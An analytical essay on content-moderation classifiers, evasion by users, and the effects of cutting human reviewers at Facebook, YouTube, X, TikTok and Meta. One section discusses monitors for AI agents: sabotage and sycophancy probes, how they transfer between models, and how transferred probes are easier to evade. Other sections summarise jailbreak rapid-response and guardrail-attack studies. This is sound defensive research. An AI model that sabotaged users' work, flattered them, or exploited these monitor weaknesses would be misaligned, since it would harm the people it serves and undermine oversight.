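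Evasion can also happen within a single conversation. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million chat messages from four games on the platform in 2024 and 2025. Roblox's filter had masked text in about 4% of them. The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages had been filtered before. These users kept refining their methods, for example by splitting their meaning across several messages so that no single one revealed it. The filter replaces forbidden text with hash signs, so users can immediately see which attempts failed. Because the researchers chose users who had already been filtered, the study shows how evasion develops but not how common it is.

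Malware authors use public virus scanners in the same way, adjusting a program until nothing flags it. However, in *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) built a detector that performed as well after a year without retraining, partly because it looks at what programs do, which is harder to disguise than their code.

Coded language is less useful for evading classifiers when strangers have to understand the message. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees. They asked seven language models to spot the misinformation and recover the original words. It took an average of 2.7 code words for half of the statements to escape detection by GPT-4o-mini, but with just one code word, the model recovered the original only 40% of the time. One kind of misspelling left most words recoverable,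 but the model still flagged more than 80% of those statements at the highest degree of alteration.

These tests used language models in place of human readers and gave them each statement without context. But a drug seller's regular customers already know the code, so the limit probably protects the public from coded disinformation better than it stops trade between people who know each other.

### Meta's case for handing the chase to AI

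In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) considers some work "better-suited to technology" than to human reviewers, including areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics. The company expects its newer systems to keep up with changing code words, emoji meanings and slang in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

There is a good argument for replacing human reviewers with a language model. A reviewer sees a few hundred posts a day and may not speak the language they are written in. A language model can compare thousands of posts, detect that an odd phrase keeps appearing beside prices and delivery times, and apply that finding across the platform at once. Editing a written policy is also faster than retraining a classifier. In the timing example, these advantages shorten the platform's response time.

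Meta's early tests, in which AI found scams that review teams had missed, support the claim that the systems detect more scams at the time of testing. They don't show how the systems perform after scammers have had six months to study them. A language model with a fixed prompt is also a fixed rule. For most kinds of alteration, all seven models in the study by Fillies and colleagues became worse at detecting misinformation as the wording moved further from the original. Scammers can use language models to generate new wordings, too.

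Meta's plan still has people training and evaluating the systems. The claim that AI follows changing tactics better than reviewers do may well be right, but it supports moving people from reviewing posts to finding and labeling new tactics, not cutting both kinds of work.

### When the watched party is an AI model

An AI monitor may face both users who try to get past it and changes in the AI system it watches. A company knows in advance when it will release a new model, but the release replaces the whole population that the monitor learned from. The new model may encode the same ideas differently in its activations, make different mistakes, or be able to cause harm that the old one could not.

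Real violations are also too rare to supply many labels. Suppose an AI agent sabotages its user's work in one session out of 100,000, and people label 1,000 random sessions a day. They will find one case every hundred days on average. If the company replaces the model every two months, it will more often than not retire a model before finding a real example. Developers therefore build their training data from staged tests, from attacks by paid testers and from conversations that other models write or label. A monitor can do well on all of these and still miss real violations.

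Some staged examples are easier to reuse than others when the model changes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes statements that are false given the text the model was shown from statements that contradict what the model believes. If a document says that a test failed and the reply says that it passed, the reply is false whichever model wrote it, so the label can be reused. To label the second kind, someone has to establish what that particular model believes. The researchers trained probes on a large, varied set of the first kind and report that the probes detect sabotage effectively.

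Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured how much this difference matters by moving probes between six language models without new labels. For each move, they ran the same 600 ordinary sentences through both models, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. When the label depended only on the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance ROC-AUC.

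The probes did much worse at predicting sycophancy, meaning a model changing its answer to agree with the user. ROC-AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. Much of the problem was that the models gave in on different prompts. Agreement between the labels for different models was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each new release therefore brings concept drift, in which an old label can be wrong for the new model. Realigning activations won't correct that label.

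Moving a probe to a new model saves fewer labels than its high scores suggest. On four tasks, the moved probes did about as well as probes trained from scratch on 4 to 57 labels from the new model. Alpman and Altun say that organisations with their original labeled prompts should usually run them through the new model and retrain. A company that cuts its labelers should therefore keep the labeled prompts as well as the finished probe.

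The moved probes were also easier to evade. The researchers gave an attacker 20 tries at disguising a prompt and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The moved probe caught 50% of the attacks, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the new model, although ROC-AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

Findings on smaller changes to a model seem to conflict. As the opening section reported, Duan found that fine-tuning often made unchanged probes stale. In about one case in seven, ROC-AUC dropped below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes still work unchanged on models distilled from the original, meaning models trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs.

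The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. The distillation study used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that look similar. In Duan's results, the XSTest probe was the most robust of the four, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the personal information probe. Alpman and Altun's probes also transferred almost perfectly on XSTest. A team that checks its monitors only on XSTest could easily conclude that they all still work after an update. Duan tested only two small open models, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones, but the spread between tasks is a reason to recheck each monitor separately.

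New kinds of misuse can defeat a monitor even when the monitored model stays the same. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 that he had written for the study. The classifier with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of the published prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones. Another classifier's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that the classifiers had been trained on the published prompts. Many of his new prompts also presented harmful requests as business or research, which would make them harder for any classifier. The test can't separate these two explanations, and 145 prompts from one author are a small sample. Still, an organisation that relies on a public test score has little idea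 how its classifier will handle new kinds of misuse.

More varied training data helps classifiers handle changes in behaviour, but it doesn't help much against attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes for detecting cyberattacks needed both better designs and varied training data to handle new kinds of traffic. They concede that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

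### Retraining from a few fresh examples

If evaders will always find gaps, the defender can try to close each one faster. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known ways to jailbreak a language model. A second language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful requests, and the team retrained a safety classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

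The retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it had not trained on by a factor of more than 15. It blocked harmless requests only slightly more often. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them usually helped less.

In the timing example, a method like this could cut the platform's response time from five days to one. If evaders still needed 10 days to find each gap, a gap would be open 9% of the time instead of 33%. But somebody has to find that one example first. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise successful attacks afterwards, and in their experiment another model recognised them. A company that has dismissed the people who look for new attacks can retrain its classifier in a day and still leave a gap open for months.

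As long as attacks change gradually, a classifier can supply some of its own labels. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own labels, using human labels only from the first month. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining. The method fails on a completely new attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from that mistake.

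To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that separates the suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it. The system combines the jailbreak with other requests that the model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers them. It caught some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed, but it was less accurate overall, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

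When only a few new labels are available, the choice of which items to label matters. *DriftGuard* (2026) compared ways of updating a classifier for toxic comments. Training on high-risk and uncertain items gave a better balance between catching toxic comments and overall performance than training on a balanced random sample, although the random sample led to fewer misses by one measure. When people are trying to evade the classifier, I would always include some randomly chosen items, because the classifier confidently labels a successful evasion "harmless", so a search for uncertain items will miss it.

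Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give an idea of how many labels a repair takes. They added a probe to Llama Guard 3, Meta's publicly available safety classifier, to estimate when the classifier's verdicts were wrong and reverse them. Then they mixed one unfamiliar category of harm at a time into recorded traffic. When an automatic alarm went off, they labeled new items in batches of 300 and refitted the probe. They accepted the repair only if neither recall nor the share of harmless items blocked was more than five percentage points worse than before.

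Retraining the probe worked in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, with a median of 600 labels, including those used to check the repair. In 13 episodes, the probe failed the check no matter how many of the available labels were used. Retraining the classifier as well was tried in one of these, and it brought performance back up to standard. A language model supplied the labels, and the simulated attackers did not react to the repairs, so repair would probably be harder against real attackers.

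The researchers also ran five sequences in which a new category of harm followed each successful repair. The longest included four successful repairs, and one included none. Two sequences ended when a new category, fraud in one case, failed to set off the alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no new labels to show whether the classifier was letting the harm through.

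## The 2020 pandemic, when reviewers were sent home

In mid-March 2020, Facebook sent home its Facebook and Instagram reviewers, and YouTube sent home many of its own. Both companies relied more on their classifiers until reviewers could return. These events show how the same systems behaved before, during and after a sudden loss of labelers, although nobody designed them as an experiment.

Human review never stopped completely. On a press call in May, Facebook (2020) said that a smaller group of full-time employees had taken over at first, and that most contract reviewers could by then work from home. By August most were back online. Because they could not easily review very graphic material with their families around them, the company had started bringing a few people back to the office. When a reporter on Facebook's August call asked how much human review had fallen, Rosen had no exact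 figures, so nobody outside the company can say how large a cut produced the results below.

### What happened to enforcement on Facebook and Instagram

The table shows how many times, in millions, the company acted on content, for example by removing it or covering it with a warning. The figures up to June 2020 come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Those for the third quarter come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) and from Facebook's *コミュニティ規定施行レポート* (2020), the Japanese edition of the full report. Reviewers were at work for all of the first quarter except about the last two weeks.

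| Actions, in millions | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 1.3 |
| Facebook: child nudity and exploitation | 13.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 34.9 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Facebook: drug sales | 8.8 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Facebook: hate speech | 5.7 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
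| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Instagram: hate speech | 0.84 | 0.81 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, blamed the shortage of reviewers for the drop in actions against suicide and self-injury content on Facebook and Instagram, and against child exploitation content on Instagram. When asked why such serious content needed human reviewers more than hate speech did, he said graphic material was difficult to review at home. Enforcement therefore fell partly in categories that were hard to review at home, which are not necessarily the ones classifiers find hardest.

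Instagram's child nudity and exploitation figures are the best evidence that losing reviewers reduced enforcement. Actions fell from about 1 million to 479,400, returned to 1.0 million in the third quarter when some reviewers came back, and fell again to 800,000 in the fourth. Facebook's *コミュニティ規定施行レポート* (2021) attributes both the third-quarter rise and the fourth-quarter fall mainly to changes in the company's capacity for manual review. This repeated pattern is less likely to be a coincidence than a single drop would be.

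On Facebook, the same category rose from 8.6 million to 9.5 million in the second quarter. The two services shared their rules and most of their systems, but Rosen had said in May that the company built some systems for Facebook first and applied them to Instagram later. Facebook's more mature automation may have prevented a similar drop there. Losing reviewers halved enforcement on Instagram but did not reduce it on Facebook, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen at another company.

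### Why the counts can mislead

Facebook's suicide and self-injury figures are weaker evidence. Actions fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in the quarter after the reviewers left, but they had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter. About 80% of the decline had happened by the end of March, when reviewers had been away for only two weeks. Their absence may well have contributed to the later fall, as Rosen said, but it can't explain most of the earlier one.

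Action counts also depend heavily on what people share. Rosen explained in May that removing a few viral memes can raise the count in one quarter, and that the count then drops because people have stopped sharing them. Facebook attributed the third-quarter recovery in suicide and self-injury actions, from 911,400 to 1.3 million, mainly to violating content that spread quickly in July. It also mentioned wider use of technology that finds copies.

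On Instagram, the size of the drop in the second quarter of 2020 depends on the baseline. Better matching of copies had raised the counts early that year, so the drop is larger when measured from the first quarter than from late 2019. Suicide and self-injury actions fell to 277,400, down 79% from the first quarter and 69% from late 2019. Child exploitation actions fell 52% and 30% respectively. Both falls are large on either baseline, but late 2019 is probably the fairer one for an organisation whose matching technology has not just improved.

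Facebook also misclassified some posts as violent content in the second quarter and did not discover that they broke the suicide and self-injury rule until it regained some review capacity in early September, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. By February 2021 the company had raised Instagram's second-quarter suicide and self-injury figure to 303,600. Even if misclassification accounts for that whole revision, it explains less than 3% of the fall from 1.3 million. Meta reclassified more of this content later in 2021.

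A more basic problem with using these counts to judge a classifier is that they depend on how the platform reviews flags, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose reviewers at the imaginary platform from the opening section check all 8,889 daily flags and make no mistakes. They remove 8,000 violations and leave the 889 harmless posts up. Then two-thirds of the reviewers go home. If a person must still check each flagged post before the platform removes it, the remaining reviewers check 2,963 posts a day and remove about 2,667. If the platform instead removes everything the classifier flags, it removes 8,889.

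Removals therefore fall by two-thirds or rise by 11%, depending on a management decision, while the classifier's precision and recall stay the same. Facebook's suicide and self-injury figures resemble the fall, while YouTube chose the rise.

### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company chose to let its automated systems remove more videos without human review, even though this would take down some that broke no rule. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted an especially low level of accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

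Total removals come from Tubefilter (2020), appeals from MyJoyOnline, and reinstatements from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The percentages follow from those figures.

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
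| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Removals that creators appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Removals that YouTube reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The success rate of appeals is better evidence of falling precision than the number of removals. YouTube also attributed some of the extra removals to people making more videos at home, according to IBTimes' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, but would not give upload figures. More uploads could increase both removals and appeals without making the classifier less accurate, but they would not by themselves make an appeal twice as likely to succeed. The share of removals that creators contested barely changed, so they had not become much more willing to appeal.

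People who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal, so appealed removals contain more mistakes than the rest, and we can't conclude that half of all removals were mistakes. The 1.4% that YouTube reversed is closer to a minimum, and the true share could be much higher. YouTube did not issue strikes, which count against a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. This spared creators a penalty but also gave them less reason to appeal.

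YouTube's normal practice is another reason to suspect that many mistakes went uncorrected. In an ordinary quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the automated systems have flagged. When the systems removed videos without review in the spring of 2020, any that reviewers would have cleared were removed wrongly, and creators got only 161,000 videos back.

YouTube also lost labels by skipping human review of flagged videos. When a reviewer clears a flagged video, the company gets a label for a harmless video that its classifier mistook for a violation, which is the kind of error that retraining should correct. Appeals replaced some of these labels, because people review every appeal. But 325,439 appeals could supply only a fraction of the labels that reviewers normally provide, and only for videos whose creators appealed.

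In September, YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that the machines could not be as precise as people. The company had chosen to remove too many videos rather than too few, which is defensible for videos that might endanger children. It's a poor policy for an organisation whose mistakes can seriously harm people, such as one that blocks payments or reports users to the police.

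### What Facebook could no longer measure

On the May call, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that the company had temporarily "stopped sampling and labeling content for measurement" to concentrate on removing harmful posts. Facebook therefore had no second-quarter prevalence figures for violent content or adult nudity. The third-quarter figures cover only September because Facebook did not have enough reviewers until then.

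In September, violent and graphic content made up about 0.07% of views on Facebook, compared with 0.07% to 0.08% in early 2020. (Facebook first published a figure of 0.05% to 0.06% and later corrected it.) The figure fell to 0.05% in the fourth quarter (Rosen, 2021, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*). The loss of reviewers evidently caused no lasting increase. But prevalence could have doubled in May and returned to normal by September without appearing in the published figures.

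Facebook admitted that its enforcement against suicide and self-injury content and child exploitation had suffered. For these categories, the published prevalence measure was too coarse to be much help even when people were available to calculate it. Violations are so rare that Facebook's samples often contain too few for an estimate, and sometimes none. The company therefore publishes only an upper limit, usually 0.05% of views. If prevalence rose from 0.01% to 0.04%, people would see four times as much of the content, but the published limit would stay the same.

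Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech for the third quarter of 2020, when it was 0.10% to 0.11% of views, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. It fell to between 0.07% and 0.08% in the fourth quarter. Facebook's actions against hate speech had more than doubled in the spring, from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. When a reporter asked whether people stuck at home were just posting more hate, Rosen credited the increase to automation and said that prevalence was the measure the company really wanted. He was right to want that measure, but without a figure for the spring, nobody could tell how much of the hate speech on Facebook the extra removals caught, or how many of them were mistakes.

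The collapse of the appeals process removed another source of evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that Instagram had no appeals in the second quarter. In the first quarter, Instagram had restored 16,200 posts after appeals against removals for child nudity and exploitation, about 1.6% of its actions in that category. At the same rate, it would have restored about 7,800 in the second quarter, but it restored only 10. EFF concluded that much more wrongly removed content had probably stayed down.

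Facebook continued to correct some mistakes without appeals. According to EFF, the company restored 199,200 posts removed as terrorism content in the first quarter and 533,000 in the second, a rise from 3.2% to 6.1% of actions. This could mean that the classifiers had become less accurate, or that staff found one large batch of mistakes. Such a batch occurred on Instagram in October 2020, when a temporary fault in the detection of suicide and self-injury content wrongly removed many harmless posts. Restorations in that category rose from 48,000 to 276,500 in a quarter, even though more reviewers were back at work.

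### Lost decisions or lost labels

Anyone deciding whether to cut labelers needs to know why enforcement fell. If flagged posts stayed up because nobody was there to confirm them, the company can fix this by letting the classifier remove posts without review, as YouTube did, and accepting more mistakes. If copies stayed up because nobody had added the originals to a matching bank, more automation won't help.

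Some of the damage clearly came from losing reviewers' decisions. YouTube wrongly removed more videos because no reviewer looked at them first, and Instagram's mistakes stayed in place because nobody ruled on appeals. Facebook warned people that it might not get to some user reports. All of these problems could occur without any change in the classifiers.

Unread reports explain little of the fall on Instagram, however. The company publishes the share of its actions on content that its own systems found before any user reported it. For child nudity and exploitation, that share was 97.7% in the first quarter and 95.9% in the second. Multiplying by the number of actions gives:

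| Instagram actions, by who found the content first | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Child nudity and exploitation: users | about 23,000 | about 20,000 |
| Child nudity and exploitation: automated systems | about 977,000 | about 460,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury: users | about 134,000 | about 17,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury: automated systems | about 1,166,000 | about 260,000 |

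Content that automated systems normally found first accounted for almost all of the fall in child exploitation actions and nearly 90% of the fall in suicide and self-injury actions. An organisation would therefore badly underestimate the effect of losing reviewers if it assumed they mostly deal with user complaints.

But Rosen explained in May that the AI is sometimes not confident enough to remove a post it has found, and a person has to look at it first. The missing actions could therefore be flags that nobody confirmed, or copies that the matching bank missed because nobody had judged the original. Rosen's August post supports both explanations, since it says that Facebook relied on people to review this content and to help improve the technology that finds identical or nearly identical posts.

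A matching bank can move the totals this much. Better matching helped raise Instagram's suicide and self-injury actions by 40% in early 2020. In August, Facebook found several old, widely shared pieces of child exploitation content and removed them along with their copies, which contributed to that quarter's rise of 2.9 million actions. But Instagram's quick recovery doesn't show whether waiting flags or missing bank entries caused the drop, because returning reviewers would have both cleared the flags and added new entries.

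The published figures can't separate the two effects without separate counts of matched copies, new bank entries and flagged posts still waiting for human review. Any organisation planning to cut reviewers can record these counts beforehand with almost no effort.

The most direct sign that the classifiers themselves got worse is in Facebook's figures for drug and firearm sales. Its actions on drug sales fell from 5.8 million to 4.7 million in the third quarter, and those on firearm sales fell from 1.3 million to 1.1 million. The company said a change in the number of manual reviews had temporarily affected the accuracy of its detection technology. Drug sellers keep changing their wording, so a shortage of fresh labels would probably affect drug detection first.

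Still, drug actions had been falling since late 2019, and Facebook didn't say how much accuracy changed or why. The classifiers may have lacked new training examples, or they may have worked as well as before while staff lacked the labels to check the threshold. Both problems would come from losing labels, but the second is much quicker to fix.

Stale training data is an unlikely explanation for the larger falls. In the German newspaper study, which covered the same months, the F1 of a classifier trained on older comments was about 0.09 below the control's between April and June 2020. A loss of that size would reduce enforcement, but it would not remove half or three-quarters of all actions within three months. Facebook's engineers also continued to update its classifiers, and reviewers were still making decisions that could serve as training labels.

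An organisation can learn only a limited amount from the rise in hate speech actions, because Facebook was also expanding its automation at the time. In the first quarter it expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its English detection, and in the second it expanded automation further in English, Spanish and Burmese. The pandemic sped up a reorganisation that was already under way and that *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (Rosen, 2020) had partly described. Actions stayed at about 22 million after some reviewers returned, which suggests that the new automation was a lasting addition rather than a temporary replacement for people.

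Much of that automation probably depended on labels that reviewers had made before they went home. A company with many recent labels can therefore expand automation for a few months after its labelers leave, and its enforcement figures may even improve. Facebook's reviewers began to return before anyone could learn how long that would last.

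## Planned cuts at X, TikTok and Meta

In 2020, Facebook and YouTube began bringing reviewers back within months. X, TikTok and Meta have since made cuts they intend to be permanent, so these cases cover enough time for classifiers to go out of date. The cases are harder to interpret, though, because much else changed at the same time, including the companies' rules and how they counted violations.

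### X after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) on 27 October 2022, and most of the company's employees soon left through layoffs and resignations. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later used its legal powers to find out how many of them had worked on safety. According to its *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* (2024), X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide, the moderators it employed directly by 52%, and its safety engineers by 80%.

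The figure for moderators excludes people who worked for contractors, so it doesn't show how far the supply of labels fell. The loss of engineers may have affected the classifiers more, because new labels improve a trained classifier only when someone retrains it, and X cut its engineers more deeply than its moderators.

X also became slower to respond to user reports, with its median response time rising by 20% for hateful posts and by 75% for hateful direct messages. X relied entirely on user reports to find hate in direct messages, so it had no classifier there to make up for the delay.

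The regulator also asked what share of child abuse material X had found itself, rather than through reports from users or trusted organisations. X answered 90% for the nine months before the sale and 75% for the three months after it, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023).

The drop from 90% to 75% is larger than it looks, because X went from finding nine items for every one that somebody reported to finding three. That could mean X's own detections fell by two-thirds while reports stayed the same, or that reports tripled while its detections stayed the same. The percentages don't show which happened, and they leave out any material that nobody found.

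X told the regulator that its detection had been improving since early 2022 and that by November it was finding more violating content than users reported, which would be true at either 90% or 75%. The eSafety Commissioner's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation* (2023) adds that, according to X, the rate improved again later in 2023, but gives no figure. The fall is also based on X's own numbers, and X later corrected another of its answers to the regulator, about livestreaming. But a company has little reason to invent a result that makes it look worse.

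Out-of-date labels probably did not cause the fall. X compared images with lists of known abuse material from outside bodies and updated those lists daily, so other organisations were still supplying them. X had no matching tool for known videos and relied on user reports and searches by its own specialists. Its moderators also checked everything that its tools flagged as possible new material in public posts. Losing some of these specialists and moderators could have lowered X's share of detections within days, even if every classifier worked as well as before.

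*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a university study, measured hate speech on X over a longer period, from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English posts containing slurs, then filtered out those that were probably harmless or pornographic using Google's Perspective, a program that scores how toxic a text is. By their estimate, hateful posts rose from an average of 2,179 a week before the sale to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%, while ordinary posts increased by 8%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%.

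The researchers checked the filter by reading 100 random posts from before filtering and 100 from after. They judged 44 of the first group and 91 of the second clearly harmful. The filter's precision was therefore good, but a search for slurs can't find hate expressed in other words.

An earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), found a larger rise of roughly 100% in the first weeks. Hickey and colleagues think the gap is mostly because they used a different baseline period and dropped a common insult about intelligence that often didn't target any group. Even outside researchers' estimates of the increase depend on what they count as hate.

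Other changes could explain the increase, so it also doesn't show that X's classifiers had got worse. Hickey and colleagues make no claim about its cause. The increase began just before the sale, perhaps because users expected looser moderation, and a US election came soon after the sale. X also let banned users return. The regulator understood that X had reinstated 6,103 accounts in Australia alone by the end of May 2023, and X gave them no extra scrutiny. In April 2023 X removed protections for transgender people from its hate policy. Posts with transphobic slurs rose more than any other kind, from 115 a week to 418, although a controversy over a beer advertisement that month caused the largest spike.

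X cut off the team's access to its data during the study, which left a smaller sample of ordinary posts for 2023. An organisation that cuts its own measurement can still learn from outsiders, but only if it lets them collect the data.

### TikTok's automation rate

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company says automation already handles most moderation. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection.

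Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the automated systems miss. She listed terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm among the things she saw. TikTok's own figures are consistent with a good deal of such work, since 3% of 188 million is 5.6 million videos in three months, or about 62,000 a day. But her account describes what moderators did while they were there, so it can't establish how much harmful material stayed up after others left.

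The automation rate can't establish that either, because it rises when moderators remove fewer videos. Suppose programs remove 970 videos and moderators remove 30 that the programs missed. The automation rate is 97%. If half the moderators leave and the rest find only 15, the rate rises to 98.5%, while 15 more harmful videos stay online. The rate also rises when the programs wrongly remove more harmless videos.

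The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which is closer to what an outsider needs. But an error rate for removed videos leaves out every harmful video that stayed up. If the company counts only successful appeals as errors, the rate also leaves out wrong removals that nobody contested, and YouTube probably had many of those in 2020.

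### Meta first cut back its automation

Meta's changes in January 2025 reduced automated enforcement rather than human review. The company kept searching for illegal and severe content, but relied more on user reports before acting on lesser violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules.

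Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By the summer the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A company can achieve much of this reduction by removing fewer posts. If 15% of removals are mistakes, a company that removes 1,000 posts makes 150 mistakes, and one that removes 500 makes 75.

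Meta did remove much less content. Its removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), and those for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. These are not US figures, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from removing less.

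Some evidence suggests that precision also improved. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten actions in December 2024 were mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Higher thresholds would be expected to increase both precision and the number of missed violations.

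### New labeling changed the prevalence figures

Those missed violations should show up in Meta's prevalence figures. The company reported little change for most kinds of content, but a large rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook. The first two rows below come from Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025, the late 2025 figures from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the latest from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

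| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label the samples |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

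In the missing quarter, April to June 2025, prevalence rose again, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. This is the clearest admission in the series that looser enforcement let more harmful content through.

The reported prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in eighteen months, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much more of it people saw. When labelers start applying a rule differently, the same videos can produce a higher figure. Reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram also rose, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta again attributed the apparent increase to changes in training and review.

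A company can avoid this problem by having people label one quarter's sample under both the old procedure and the new one. If labelers find 9 violating views in 10,000 under the old procedure and 15 in the same sample under the new one, the change in procedure accounts for a rise of 0.06 percentage points, and any further rise has another cause. Without this overlap, the company can't compare figures from before and after the change, which is when it most needs to.

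Changes to the rules can make prevalence misleading too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta's new policy. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

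Both statements can be true. Abuse of a few hundred politicians can grow enormously without much effect on Meta's measure, which is a share of all views. That measure also covers only content that breaks Meta's current rules. If the imaginary platform from earlier sections has 10,000 violations a day and a new rule permits 2,000 of them, reported prevalence drops from 0.10% to 0.08% even if users post the same things. CCDH's counts also have a weakness, since politics may have become angrier between the two periods. To separate these causes, Meta would have to publish prevalence under the old rules as well.

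### Language models take over review

Under its March 2026 plan to give AI more of the enforcement work, Meta would also rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture over the next few years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta employed thousands of contractors to review content but did not disclose how many it would cut.

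The Financial Times later reported that language models had replaced people for half of all review requests, and that Meta planned to raise their share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026 (heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report). Another summary, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the first half of this shift to 2025. If that is right, the change was well under way before Meta announced it, and figures from late 2025 can't serve as a clean baseline.

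The shift also reduces the supply of new labels. People once decided every review request. When language models decide half, people decide 500 of every 1,000 requests, and when the models decide 90%, people decide 100. Those 100 are likely to be mostly difficult or sensitive cases, because Meta plans to keep people for those. Such labels help settle how a rule applies, but they are a poor guide to how often the models make mistakes on ordinary posts.

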